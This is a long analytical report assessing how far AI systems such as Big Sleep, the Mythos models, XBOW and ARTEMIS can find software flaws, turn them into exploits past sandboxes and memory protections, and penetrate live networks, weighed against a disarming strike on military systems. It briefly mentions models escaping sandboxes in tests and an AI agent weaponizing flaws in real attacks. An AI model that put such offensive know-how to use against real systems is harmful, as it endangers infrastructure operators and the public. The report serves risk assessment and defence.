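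The organisers did not score five tasks because the tasks had no harness. Two of these involved FreeRTOS, an operating system for small embedded devices, and lwIP, which connects such devices to networks. Both are more like the software in a weapon's electronics than a PDF library is. DARPA has since released a tool that generates harnesses automatically, so the lack of one may not remain an obstacle for anyone who has the source code.

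The 86% success rate covers only planted flaws. No such rate can be calculated for real flaws, because nobody knows how many the 54 million lines contained. One of the final's targets was OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, but Zhang and colleagues' list of real flaws includes none from it. In January 2026 the OpenSSL project announced twelve flaws that an AI system from the firm AISLE had found, according to a post quoted in Schneier's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026). The contest systems may well have missed some of these, which is a reason to doubt that they could have searched any program thoroughly, and to think that AI soon got much better at it.

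### Why a crash is not yet an exploit

In the contest, any input that made the program crash, hang or run out of memory counted as proof of a flaw. An attacker who wants control of a computer needs considerably more. The flaw has to work in the ordinary version of the program, not only in the test build, where sanitizers stop the program at errors it might otherwise survive. The attacker also has to reach the flaw from outside. A test harness passes data straight to an inner function, but the complete program may reject the same data before it gets that far. Even if the attacker reaches the flaw, protections such as a randomized memory layout may limit the attacker to causing a crash.

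Zhang and colleagues list 25 real flaws from the final, more than DARPA's original 18. They list only two as buffer overflows, one in curl and one in Wireshark. At least ten of the 15 flaws in Java programs make the program run out of memory or of stack space, the memory it uses to keep track of unfinished tasks. That kind of flaw can stop a program but gives the attacker no obvious way to take it over.

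Specialists who later checked the findings reproduced 27 candidate issues, but Woeste reports that some were not security problems. For example, the developers of Apache POI, a library for reading Office documents, warn users to expect errors when it processes a document, so triggering an error is not an attack.

A crash is more useful to an attacker who wants to disable a system than to a spy. If a single message could crash a warning computer every time it restarted, the attacker would not need full control of the computer. Such disruption might gain the attacker a few minutes in a disarming strike. But the attacker would need a way to keep delivering the message, and the operators would notice the failure immediately.

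### Reasons to expect some carry-over

Military systems also contain code that anyone can study. DARPA (2024) described the five semifinal projects, including the Linux kernel and SQLite, as critical to both national security and industry. Cybersecurity Dive reports that makers of infrastructure equipment routinely use small open-source packages in embedded devices. Weapons manufacturers very likely sometimes do too. An attacker studying these components has nearly everything the contest entrants had. A vulnerability in a popular component could also be present in many targets at once. The attacker would still have to learn which systems contain the component, which version they use, and whether outside data ever reaches the flawed code.

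Commercial components are harder to analyze because their makers usually keep the source code private, but AI is making progress there too. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that located all 64 vulnerable functions in a test set of compiled Windows components and produced a confirmed crash in 67.5% of cases.

An attacker might also steal the source code of custom military software. The attacker would need to copy it only once, and could take it from the contractor that wrote it instead of from the isolated system that runs it. With the code, the attacker could probably build at least parts of the program and have AI write the harnesses. The contest would then be a fairly good guide to the attacker's chances of finding flaws, but not of getting an exploit onto the system.

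The strongest models have also improved a great deal. The finalists relied on models such as GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, which were current in mid-2025. If AI hacking ability has kept doubling every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, then by December 2026 models could handle tasks about ten times as long as they could at the time of the final. Models also need less elaborate supporting software. CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source cloud software, says in *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) that many commercially available models can find vulnerabilities from simple prompts, though it also complains about the number of worthless reports that result. Researchers have started to test agents without the help that the contest provided. The test in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) gives agents a compiled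 part of Windows, but no entry points or hints about what kind of flaw to look for.

People still add a lot. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs across 19 open-source projects in one week, but dozens of the company's engineers worked alongside models such as GPT-5.5-Cyber. A state could assemble a similar team, so the results of the contest, which banned human help, probably understate what a serious attacker could find.

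The results carry over fairly well to the open-source parts of military systems, and poorly to custom code that the attacker has not obtained. They carry over best to defence, because a defence ministry or its contractors can often get the source code, the build tools and the real hardware, and can fix a crash without first finding out whether anyone could exploit it. Persuading them to do this is harder. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at Theori, told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had signed agreements with fewer than five critical-infrastructure organisations to search for flaws, and that slower-moving companies and industries had been hard to persuade. If armed forces are equally slow, an attacker could search the same components first.

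## What has Google's Big Sleep found?

Big Sleep is an AI agent that Google built to find unknown flaws in software people already use. These flaws occur naturally, unlike most of those in the AI Cyber Challenge, which were planted. Big Sleep found a flaw in the database engine SQLite in 2024 and a batch of 20 in other open-source software in 2025, and it now checks changes to Google's Chrome browser every day. Google also says Big Sleep helped stop attackers who were about to use another SQLite flaw, though outsiders can check only part of that account.

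### From Project Naptime to Big Sleep

Big Sleep grew out of Project Naptime, which Google's security research team, Project Zero, began in mid-2023. Glazunov and Brand (2024) thought that existing tests underrated language models by not letting them work as a human researcher would. In one such test, Meta's CyberSecEval 2, the model received the source code of a small program and had to reply with an input that would break it, without first running the program or writing out any reasoning.

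Naptime gave the model four tools:

- A code browser shows the source of any function and finds the places that use it.
- A Python tool runs short scripts, for example to calculate an exact value or build a complicated input.
- A debugger runs the program on a chosen input, pauses it at chosen points and shows what is in memory.
- A reporter ends the attempt, either by giving up or by submitting a result. A separate controller then checks whether the program really crashes.

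The automatic check matters because a language model can plausibly describe a flaw that does not exist. Naptime also made several independent attempts at each problem, since models were bad at pursuing more than one hypothesis per attempt.

Naptime's tools greatly improved GPT-4 Turbo's scores on CyberSecEval 2. On the buffer overflow tests, the model scored 0.20 out of 1 with the original prompt and 20 attempts. With Naptime, it scored 0.71 on one attempt and 1.00 with 20. On a harder set of memory flaws it reached 0.76, against a previous best of 0.24, but some of those problems had an unintended easy solution. When Glazunov and Brand removed it, the score fell to 0.55.

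The tests used small artificial programs, each guaranteed to contain a flaw that the model could reach by supplying an input. Glazunov and Brand point out that much of real security research is working out where to look, which the tests did not measure.

### The first SQLite flaw

By late 2024 Naptime had become Big Sleep, a joint project with Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. That November the team announced its first find in real software, a memory flaw in SQLite. Team Atlanta, which later won the AI Cyber Challenge, had found a bug in SQLite during the contest's semifinal. That bug prompted Google to look for a more serious one, according to Google Project Zero (2024).

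The team narrowed its search with variant analysis, which means looking for flaws similar to one already fixed. Programmers often repeat a mistake elsewhere or fix only one instance of it. The team collected recent changes to SQLite's code and threw out the trivial ones. It then gave the agent the text of a change with the programmer's description, and asked it to find related problems still in the current code.

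The successful run used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, and went roughly as follows:

1. The agent read the change and guessed that SQLite might mishandle certain search conditions on virtual tables, whose contents come from code instead of from stored data.
2. It adapted a test that came with the change and ran it. The test failed because it needed an extension that this copy of SQLite lacked.
3. It searched the code for a virtual table that it could use instead, and chose one that generates a series of numbers.
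4. It wrote queries for that table until one crashed the program. The bug was slightly different from the one it had guessed.
5. It worked out the cause and wrote a summary that was almost ready to send to SQLite's developers.

SQLite refers to a table's columns by number, but uses −1 to mean the row's ID. The bug was in a function that treated −1 as an ordinary column number, subtracted one, and tried to write to position −2 of a list. That position lies before the start of the list, so the write damages neighbouring memory. In Google's tests, it damaged an address that the program was about to use. The team judged that an attacker could probably exploit this, but did not present an exploit. The crash came from a debugging check that the ordinary version of SQLite leaves out.

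SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day Google reported it, before it reached an official release, so an attacker who found it at the same time would have gained nothing.

Google Project Zero also tested whether a conventional fuzzer would find the flaw, and it did not after 150 hours of processor time. This is a fairly weak comparison, because the fuzzer was poorly suited to the strict format of database queries. The standard fuzzing set-ups for SQLite had missed the flaw because one left out the extension that contained it and another used an older version of the function. Two years ago, the team thought that a fuzzer designed for the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep, but models have improved enormously since then.

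### Did Big Sleep stop an attack?

In July 2025, Google's president of global affairs said in *A summer of security* (Walker, 2025) that Big Sleep had discovered a critical SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965, that only attackers knew about. Walker said Google had predicted that the attackers were about to use it and had "cut it off beforehand". Walker believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw in the wild.

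A Google spokesperson gave a fuller account in The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*. Google's threat intelligence analysts, who track hacking groups, had found traces of attackers preparing to use a zero-day, but couldn't tell what it was. They passed their limited clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to identify the flaw. Joyce (2025), who runs the threat intelligence group, added in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that a person doing Big Sleep's job would have had to pore over two versions of some open-source code. This suggests that the clues narrowed the search considerably, perhaps to the differences between two versions.

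Google would not name the attackers or describe the clues, and it refused to give SecurityWeek technical details. SecurityWeek reported in *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* that it was unclear what Big Sleep had been told or how Google knew an attack was coming. SecurityWeek also found no reports of anyone ever exploiting a SQLite flaw in a real attack. That is a reason for some caution about Google's claim, although many attacks never become public.

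MITRE's public catalogue entry for the flaw, *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), supports a more modest version of the story. It credits the discovery to Vlad Stolyarov, an analyst at Google, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep". In the entry, Google scores the flaw's severity at 7.2 out of 10, which is high but not critical, and rates the attack as complex. An advisory from SQLite's developers, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), adds that the attacker must already be able to insert their own database commands into the application. The flaw would therefore be most useful to someone who had already found another weakness in that application.

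Outsiders can be confident that the flaw was real, that it affected versions of SQLite before 3.50.2, and that an AI agent helped a human analyst find it. The developers released the fix in late June 2025, more than two weeks before Google's announcement. In April 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA classed the flaw as having a proof of concept, a lower category than active exploitation. That classification is consistent with Google having stopped an attack in time, but also with no attack having been close.

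Outsiders can't tell how much of the work Big Sleep did, whether Stolyarov would have found the flaw without it, or whom the attackers meant to target. The core of Google's account is probably true, since the company had specific evidence that somebody was preparing an attack and found a real flaw when it looked. But whether the attack was "foiled" depends on what the attackers would have done next, and only Google has the evidence about that.

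If the account is accurate, the attackers knew about the flaw first, but their preparations left traces and they lost the chance to use it. Although Google did not make this point, an attacker planning a disarming strike would have to avoid leaving such traces for much longer. But the public rarely hears about preparations that nobody notices, so one failure is weak evidence of how often attackers succeed in hiding them.

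Joyce also wrote that Google had not yet seen an AI agent carry out an attack. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Google now says it has.

### Finds since August 2025

Google announced 20 flaws on August 4, 2025. According to iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI*, Big Sleep found and reproduced each one without human help during a large-scale run. The affected software included the in-memory database Redis, a JavaScript engine, a graphics layer and a set of printer filters. Dataconomy also names the image editor ImageMagick and the audio and video library FFmpeg. Google rated all 20 flaws as equally urgent to fix, but their potential impact ranged from low to high.

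This batch is better evidence of a general ability than either SQLite flaw, because it covers several unrelated programs. But some of Big Sleep's finds were minor. The site It's FOSS describes a flaw in FFmpeg's code for decoding a LucasArts video format. The flaw affected the first 10–20 frames of a game from 1995. Most systems would never run this code, although even an obscure decoder can matter if a program opens any file a stranger sends it.

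The reports also made work for volunteers. Finding flaws automatically does not help a defender much if nobody has time to fix them. In *fuzzer and security issues*, FFmpeg developer Michael (2025) wrote that the project had 17 open security flaws from Google's fuzzing service, that reports were arriving faster, and that some now came entirely from Big Sleep. The stream of security issues was one reason FFmpeg 8.0 was released late.

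Google can fix its own software faster. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that Big Sleep found flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and graphics code in 2025. Chrome's developers have since added Big Sleep and CodeMender, another Google AI security tool, to their testing system. The two check all code changes every 24 hours, and in May 2026 they stopped more than 20 flaws, including a critical one, from reaching users.

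Google's report also gives much larger figures, which combine Big Sleep's finds with bugs found by others. Chrome 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 major versions combined. In early 2026, the Chrome team built a separate agent, based on Gemini, that searches the whole browser. It found a bug that had been in Chrome for over 13 years. An attacker who had taken over the part of Chrome that displays web pages could use the bug to make the browser read files on the user's computer. By March, outsiders had also sent in more bug reports than in all of 2025. In *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security*, Bawa (2026) attributes the rise in security bugs to AI models getting better at finding them.

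Google had fixed more than 1,800 Chrome bugs in 2026 by the end of July, according to SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace*. Chrome 152, in August, had 327 security fixes, according to Google (2026), and Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) lists 230 for Chrome 153 in September. Both versions fixed at least one critical flaw that Google had found itself, but the release notes credit these flaws only to "Google", so we can't tell which tool or person found them.

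Attackers still find some flaws in Chrome before Google does, even though Google has the source code, excellent AI and a large security team. The Hacker News' *Google Chrome* reports that in November 2026 Google fixed the eighth Chrome zero-day of the year that attackers were already using. A defence ministry that searches its own software with AI should expect to miss some flaws as well.

### Could an attacker use the same method?

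An attacker could copy most of what Google did with open-source software, because the code is public and so is the history of changes that gave Big Sleep its starting points. Google's newer Chrome agent can use open-weight models as well as proprietary ones, so the approach doesn't depend on access to one company's best model. Google has not said what each Big Sleep discovery costs, but a tool that checks every change to Chrome each day must be cheap enough for routine use.

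Defenders have a timing advantage because Google can search a code change for flaws before the software is released, while an attacker needs a flaw that is in the target's copy and stays there until the attack. For custom military software, the attacker may have neither the source code nor any record of past fixes, and would then have no starting point for variant analysis.

Open-source components narrow that gap somewhat. In the catalogue entry for the July 2025 flaw, Siemens lists two of its products as affected, one of them an access controller in its Ruggedcom line of industrial network equipment. This is an example of a shared flaw, where one mistake in SQLite ends up in products from a company that didn't write the code.

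Even if military equipment contained SQLite, an attacker would still have to get a malicious query to it. Big Sleep didn't have to do this, because its debugger passed each input straight to the program. Google's Chrome agents read source code on locked-down machines without general internet access, so they don't have to break into a network or evade defenders. Big Sleep's published finds also don't include a finished exploit for either SQLite flaw. Anthropic's Mythos provides much better evidence about exploit development.

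## Can AI turn the flaws it finds into working attacks?

Anthropic's Claude Mythos models can turn many flaws in widely used software into working exploits, often without human help. Their measured success rates range from about 0.1% to 98%, mostly because testers chose different flaws and left different software protections on.

### Why finding a flaw is the easier part

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research group that tracks AI progress, treats finding flaws and developing exploits as separate abilities. Most attacks on software flaws need both. A fuzzer can find a crash by luck, but it almost never produces an exploit that way because modern software has several layers of protection.

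When memory is randomized, an attacker who uses a flaw to overwrite memory doesn't know what they are overwriting. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that attackers usually get around this by chaining two flaws, one that reveals what is in memory and one that changes it.

A sandbox confines risky code, so an attacker who takes over that code can't touch the rest of the computer. Chrome has one sandbox around the objects that a page's JavaScript creates and another around the whole process that displays the page. An attacker usually needs another flaw to escape each one.

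Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, measured where models get stuck. They gave nine models 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, with its usual protections on. The models received the source code and the patch for each flaw, so they didn't have to find anything. Each model had three attempts per flaw, and an automatic checker recorded how far it got. For three of the models, the number of flaws that reached each stage was:

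| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Trigger the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Gain some control of memory inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Locate, read or change memory outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Run code of the attacker's choice | 18 | 0 | 0 |

All three models could trigger more than half of the flaws, but only Mythos Preview regularly got past the inner sandbox. GPT-5.5 completed one exploit when it used OpenAI's own coding tool. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), even a complete success gives an attacker control of only one browser tab, so taking over the whole computer would still require escaping the outer sandbox.

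A Mythos Preview run cost $204 on average. Three runs on each of 41 flaws would cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 per flaw exploited, counting failed runs. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for any of these flaws.

### Anthropic's tests in April 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, mainly to help them patch their software. The best-known result from Anthropic's own tests involves crashes that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine. Mozilla fixed them in the next version. Anthropic gave models the crashes and asked for an exploit that would copy a secret file. Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got partway on 29 more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026)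 for Mythos Preview gives the number of attempts as 250, which makes Mythos Preview's success rate 72%.

That figure needs two large qualifications. The test left out the browser's process sandbox and other defences, so the exploits would not have taken over a real user's computer. And almost every success relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic ran the test without them, Mythos Preview still made some progress in 85% of attempts but produced a complete exploit in only 4.4%, according to *Firefox 147*, a web summary of the system card's charts. However, recognising the two most useful flaws in a large pile of crashes is a valuable skill, and an attacker may need only one exploit that works.

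In a second test, Anthropic gave the models no known flaws to start from and ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points, places where data enters a program, in roughly 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes of the less serious kinds. In ten fully patched programs, it took full control of what the program would do next, which Opus 4.6 never did. Ten in 7,000 is a success rate of about 0.14%. That low rate matters much more to an attacker who needs a way into one particular system than to one who can choose any target.

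Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview about 1,000 times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and often used in firewalls and routers. The runs cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker repeatedly crash any OpenBSD machine that accepted ordinary internet connections. An attacker could use it to knock a firewall offline but not to take it over. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, although nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

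The most impressive complete attack that Anthropic described was on FreeBSD, a related operating system. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in its file-sharing service and wrote an exploit that gave anyone on the internet full control of a server running that service. The work was done within several hours, with no human help after the first request. But the protections that normally stop this kind of attack happened not to cover that code, and FreeBSD does not randomize where its kernel, the core of the system, sits in memory. The case is therefore strong evidence that AI can find and exploit a flaw on its own, but weaker evidence that it can defeat good protections.

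### Where Mythos Preview failed

Linux was much harder to attack. Mythos Preview found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them remotely, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to the kernel's layered defences. The model did much better when it started with an ordinary user account on the machine, writing nearly a dozen exploits that chained two to four flaws to gain full control. In another test, it picked 40 promising flaws from a list of 100 known ones and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. One of these exploits took under a day and cost less than $2,000.

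The difference matters for a disarming strike because an attacker can't use an exploit that needs an account until they have a foothold. An exploit that works over the network can provide that foothold, as long as the attacker can send data to the machine.

Mythos Preview also found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that cloud companies use to keep customers' programs apart on shared computers. An attacker could easily use the flaw to crash the host computer, but the model could not use it to take control. According to Anthropic, outside testers found that an early version of Mythos Preview was good at escaping sandboxes through known flaws and configuration mistakes, but it found no new exploit for a properly configured sandbox with current patches. These failures are from April 2026, and newer models may have overcome some of them.

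### Software without source code

Results on closed-source programs are especially relevant to military software. Anthropic had Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source code from a compiled program, then search the reconstruction for flaws and check them against the original program. Carlini and colleagues report that this method worked on closed-source browsers and operating systems. The model's findings included ways to crash servers remotely, flaws in smartphone firmware that gave full control of the phone, and chains of flaws that gave full control of desktop computers.

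This makes the lack of source code look like a smaller obstacle than the AI Cyber Challenge suggested. Phone firmware is also closer to the software in military equipment than most of the contest's targets were. But Anthropic gave no success rate for these programs, and it withheld the details because the makers had not yet fixed the flaws. The model could also study a copy of each compiled program offline, and an attacker may not have a copy.

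Anthropic treats the ability to turn flaws into working attacks as a serious risk. Claude Fable 5.1 is the version of a newer Mythos model that it sells to the public. The model is allowed to search source code for flaws, but its safeguards block it from searching compiled programs, because people who want that search are more likely to be attackers.

### What share of attempts succeeds?

The broadest test is in Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, which covers 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and an input that triggered the flaw, and had two hours to write an exploit. In the main test, protections such as memory randomization and V8's inner sandbox were off. Wang and colleagues then turned them on and repeated only the tasks that a model had already solved. The results for Mythos Preview were:

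| Target | Flaws | Exploited with protections off | Exploited again with protections on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 520 | 107 (21%) | 25 (5%) |
| V8 | 185 | 38 (21%) | 17 (9%) |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 12 (6%) | 3 (2%) |
| All | 898 | 157 (17%) | 45 (5%) |

Standard protections therefore stopped about 70% of the exploits. They stopped an even larger share of GPT-5.5's, cutting its successes from 120 to 21. On the Linux kernel, though, GPT-5.5 had 22 successes to Mythos Preview's 12, and eight of those 22 still worked with the protections on. A state could run both kinds of model and use any exploits that worked.

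These percentages probably understate what an attacker could do. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that perhaps only 60–70% of the flaws can be exploited, even with protections off. Mythos Preview also broke into another 69 targets through a different flaw from the one it was given. Wang and colleagues did not count these as successes, but an attacker certainly would. When they allowed six hours instead of two, the number of successes kept rising well after the second hour.

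The choice of flaws greatly affects the results. With protections on, Mythos Preview exploited 44% of the V8 flaws in ExploitBench but only 9% of those in ExploitGym. ExploitBench used flaws that experts knew or strongly suspected to be exploitable, supplied the patch and allowed three attempts. ExploitGym included many crashes that a fuzzer had found, withheld the patch and allowed one attempt, with a repeat for the successes. The lower figure is a better guide to an attacker's chances with a random flaw in a target, while the higher figure is closer to the chances of an attacker who can pick the best of many flaws.

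### A smaller jump in finding flaws

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were about equal, partly because some early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview.

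The evidence on discovery is less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws reported was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free usage for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

The data-transfer tool curl is a useful test case because it is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world and its developers had already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had. Epoch AI infers that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. Or curl may have few serious flaws left, which would be encouraging for any defence ministry willing to search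 its own code as thoroughly.

Mythos Preview does seem to help with one part of discovery, sorting real flaws from false ones, because a model that can write an exploit can check its own findings. In Anthropic's tests, professional reviewers gave 89% of 198 reported flaws exactly the same severity rating as the model.

### Newer models

AI models have continued to improve quickly at exploitation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports 245 complete exploits in 250 attempts on the Firefox test, up from 221 for Mythos 5 and 181 for Mythos Preview. This test still leaves out the process sandbox and is now too easy to show further progress. On ExploitBench, with protections on, Mythos 5.1 ran code of its choice in 222 of 410 runs, or 54%. In half of these runs, the test software prompted the model to continue if it stopped early.

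Mythos 5.1 also gained full control of 17 programs from about 830 entry points. This 2% success rate isn't comparable with the earlier ten in 7,000, because Anthropic used only entry points where it already knew a crash was possible. On the same test, Mythos 5 gained full control of 13 programs, while Claude Opus 5, a cheaper model, gained full control of only four. But all three models found some flaw in 79–80% of their attempts. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic had deliberately avoided training Opus 5 on offensive tasks, which may explain why it is so much worse at exploiting flaws than at finding them.

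Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November and said it was better at finding vulnerabilities, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026).

A lead in this ability may not last long. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as good as Mythos Preview to be widely available within 6 to 12 months. Opus 5, released in July, wrote 131 Firefox exploits in 250 attempts, although the version available to customers blocks requests for exploits.

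### What cheap exploits would add to a first strike

These results show that AI can greatly reduce the time and skill an attacker needs for the second step of a disarming strike, building an exploit, if the attacker has a copy of the target's software. Penetration testers told Anthropic that some of the exploits Mythos Preview wrote in hours would have taken them weeks. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an attack in the evening and had a working one by morning.

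Cheap exploits would also weaken the defence Long described, which is to run different software on parallel systems. The attacker has to write an exploit for each system, which is a serious burden if each one takes a skilled team months, but much less so if each costs a few thousand dollars. The attacker could also replace an exploit faster after a patch disabled it. But the attacker would still have to obtain every version of the software, and AI that writes exploits does not directly help with that.

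Reliability is a harder problem. In ExploitGym, a model could reset the target and try again after a failure, and in ExploitBench it could submit as many attempts as its budget allowed. In a real attack, a failed exploit might crash the machine and alert its operators. Carlini and colleagues warn that merely rebuilding the kernel with different settings would probably break their Linux exploits, and an attacker may not know a military computer's settings. There is some evidence that AI can make exploits more reliable. For one V8 flaw where the public exploits worked only some of the time, Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Lee, one of ExploitBench's creators, had discussed the approach Mythos Preview used with another expert and dismissed it as too complex.

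Lee and Brumley did not test whether an exploit could evade security software or keep access to a machine after it first worked. In the exploit tests, the models could already reach their targets, and nobody was watching for intruders. Success meant reading a secret file or running a harmless command, so the models never had to work out how to stop a launch order or how long that would keep the crew from sending it another way.

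## What kinds of targets do autonomous penetration-testing agents beat?

Most of the targets that autonomous penetration-testing agents have beaten are public web applications and the everyday networks of universities and small companies. A penetration test is an attempt to break into a system, with the owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. Because these agents attack running systems over a network, their results are evidence about reaching the target, the third step of a disarming strike, which the exploit tests left out. The best-known agent, XBOW, topped a US ranking of bug hunters in 2025, and another, ARTEMIS, outscored nine of ten professionals on a university network.

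### How XBOW hunts for bugs

A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities in listed systems. On the platform HackerOne, each organisation sets out which systems hackers may attack, which methods they may use and what it will pay. Hackers who keep to the rules get "safe harbour", meaning the organisation won't take action against them for trying. Public programmes are open to every hacker on the platform, while private ones are by invitation. Some organisations accept reports without paying for them. According to *The 2021 Hacker Report* (2021), 57% of the hackers who take part in unpaid programmes do so to build their reputation on the platform.

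XBOW, made by a startup of the same name, specialises in web applications. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* describes a process with roughly three stages:

1. Choose targets. Staff and language models read the programmes' rules and compiled a list of websites. Software scored each site on features such as login forms, firewalls and the number of reachable pages, and grouped near-identical sites so that the agent wouldn't waste time on copies.
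2. Explore and attack. The agent starts from a web address, and sometimes a login, maps what it can reach, and tries attacks using scripts and hacking tools. It can scan thousands of applications at once.
3. Confirm. A separate check, called a validator, tests whether each attack really worked. In cross-site scripting, for example, an attacker gets a website to run their code in other visitors' browsers. The validator opens the page in an automated browser and sees whether the code runs.

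Like Naptime's automatic crash check, the validators weed out flaws that the model has only imagined. As Black Hat USA's *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (2025) explains, a reliable check lets an agent make any number of attempts without giving people more results to review. In practice, XBOW's founder put its false-positive rate at 0–10%, depending on the type of flaw, according to CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*

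XBOW works without people only in the middle of the process, though the company says it needs "no human input". Staff chose the agent's targets, and engineers adjusted it if a task took more than 100 attempts. The security team reviewed every report before submitting it, because HackerOne requires this for automated tools.

### XBOW's record on HackerOne

By late June 2025, XBOW had submitted nearly 1,060 reports. The company gives these outcomes:

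| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Accepted and fixed | 130 |
| Accepted but not fixed | 303 |
| New or awaiting a decision | 158 |
| Duplicate of another report | 208 |
| Informative, but not something the owner would fix | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |

Organisations had accepted 433 reports, about half of those they had decided on. Counting duplicates, most of which are probably real flaws that somebody else reported first, raises the share to 72%. The company writes that programme owners confirmed every submission as real, but its own figures contradict this. The record is still good, given that HackerOne said in April 2026 that only about 25% of all findings on its platform prove exploitable, although that may be a stricter standard than acceptance.

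Over 90 days, programme owners rated 54 of XBOW's findings critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. A third were critical or high, slightly above HackerOne's historical average of 26–28%. They included remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on the server, and SQL injection, which slips commands into a site's database. But cross-site scripting was probably much more common. Williams writes in *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security* that AI bots submitted over 1,100 reports to HackerOne in one reporting period, and that 78% of the valid ones were cross-site scripting. XBOW probably submitted most of those reports.

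Casey Ellis, the founder of a rival platform, told CyberScoop that the flaws such agents find vary widely in impact but are all fairly easy to test for and confirm automatically. HackerOne's co-founder, Michiel Prins, said AI struggles to find loopholes in a workflow because doing so requires understanding what the application is for. Both spoke in 2025, and newer models may do better.

### What the ranking rewards

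According to HackerOne's *Leaderboards*, the main ranking adds up reputation points. Under the rules in HackerOne's *Reputation*, an accepted report earns 7 points, plus 10 to 50 more if it wins a bounty. An informative report loses no points. An inapplicable one loses 5, or none if the hacker withdraws it, as XBOW's staff did with most of theirs. Even if every failed report lost 5 points, a hacker would gain points overall as long as more than 5 in 12 reports were accepted. XBOW's 433 accepted reports could be worth about 3,000 points before any bounties, as much as 53 reports that each won the largest bonus.

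The ranking therefore rewards hackers who try very many targets. XBOW chose from hundreds of thousands of potential targets and concentrated on particular types of flaw. We can't tell from the points how many sites it attacked without success. An agent that beat one site in 100 could still report 500 flaws after trying 50,000 sites. An attacker planning a disarming strike has a short list of targets and can't replace the difficult ones with easier ones.

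*XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025) reports that XBOW went on to rank first in the world for the second quarter of 2025 and then stopped pursuing the ranking. HackerOne now ranks companies separately from individuals. Another company, FireCompass, says its agent reached the world's top three on about $5,000 a month of computing. That result makes large-scale bug hunting look cheap, but it doesn't measure success against any particular target.

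Agents also do worse when they have to decide where to look. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* reports that agents solved nine of ten challenges when given a specific target. When they had to pick targets across a wide domain, they found only some of the same flaws, and each success typically cost 2–2.5 times as much, according to SC Media. They jumped between sites and rarely followed up promising leads.

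### ARTEMIS on a university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) is the best comparison of AI agents with human experts on a live network. Ten professionals and several AI agents had access to a university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 sections. Seven sections were open to the internet, and five required a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection for authorised users. Each professional received $2,000, a student's account and up to ten hours of active working time.

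ARTEMIS, which the researchers built for the study, has a supervising model that assigns tasks to other models. When a scan reveals something interesting, ARTEMIS starts a new sub-agent to investigate while the others keep working. As many as eight sub-agents ran at once. A separate module checks that each finding is relevant and repeatable.

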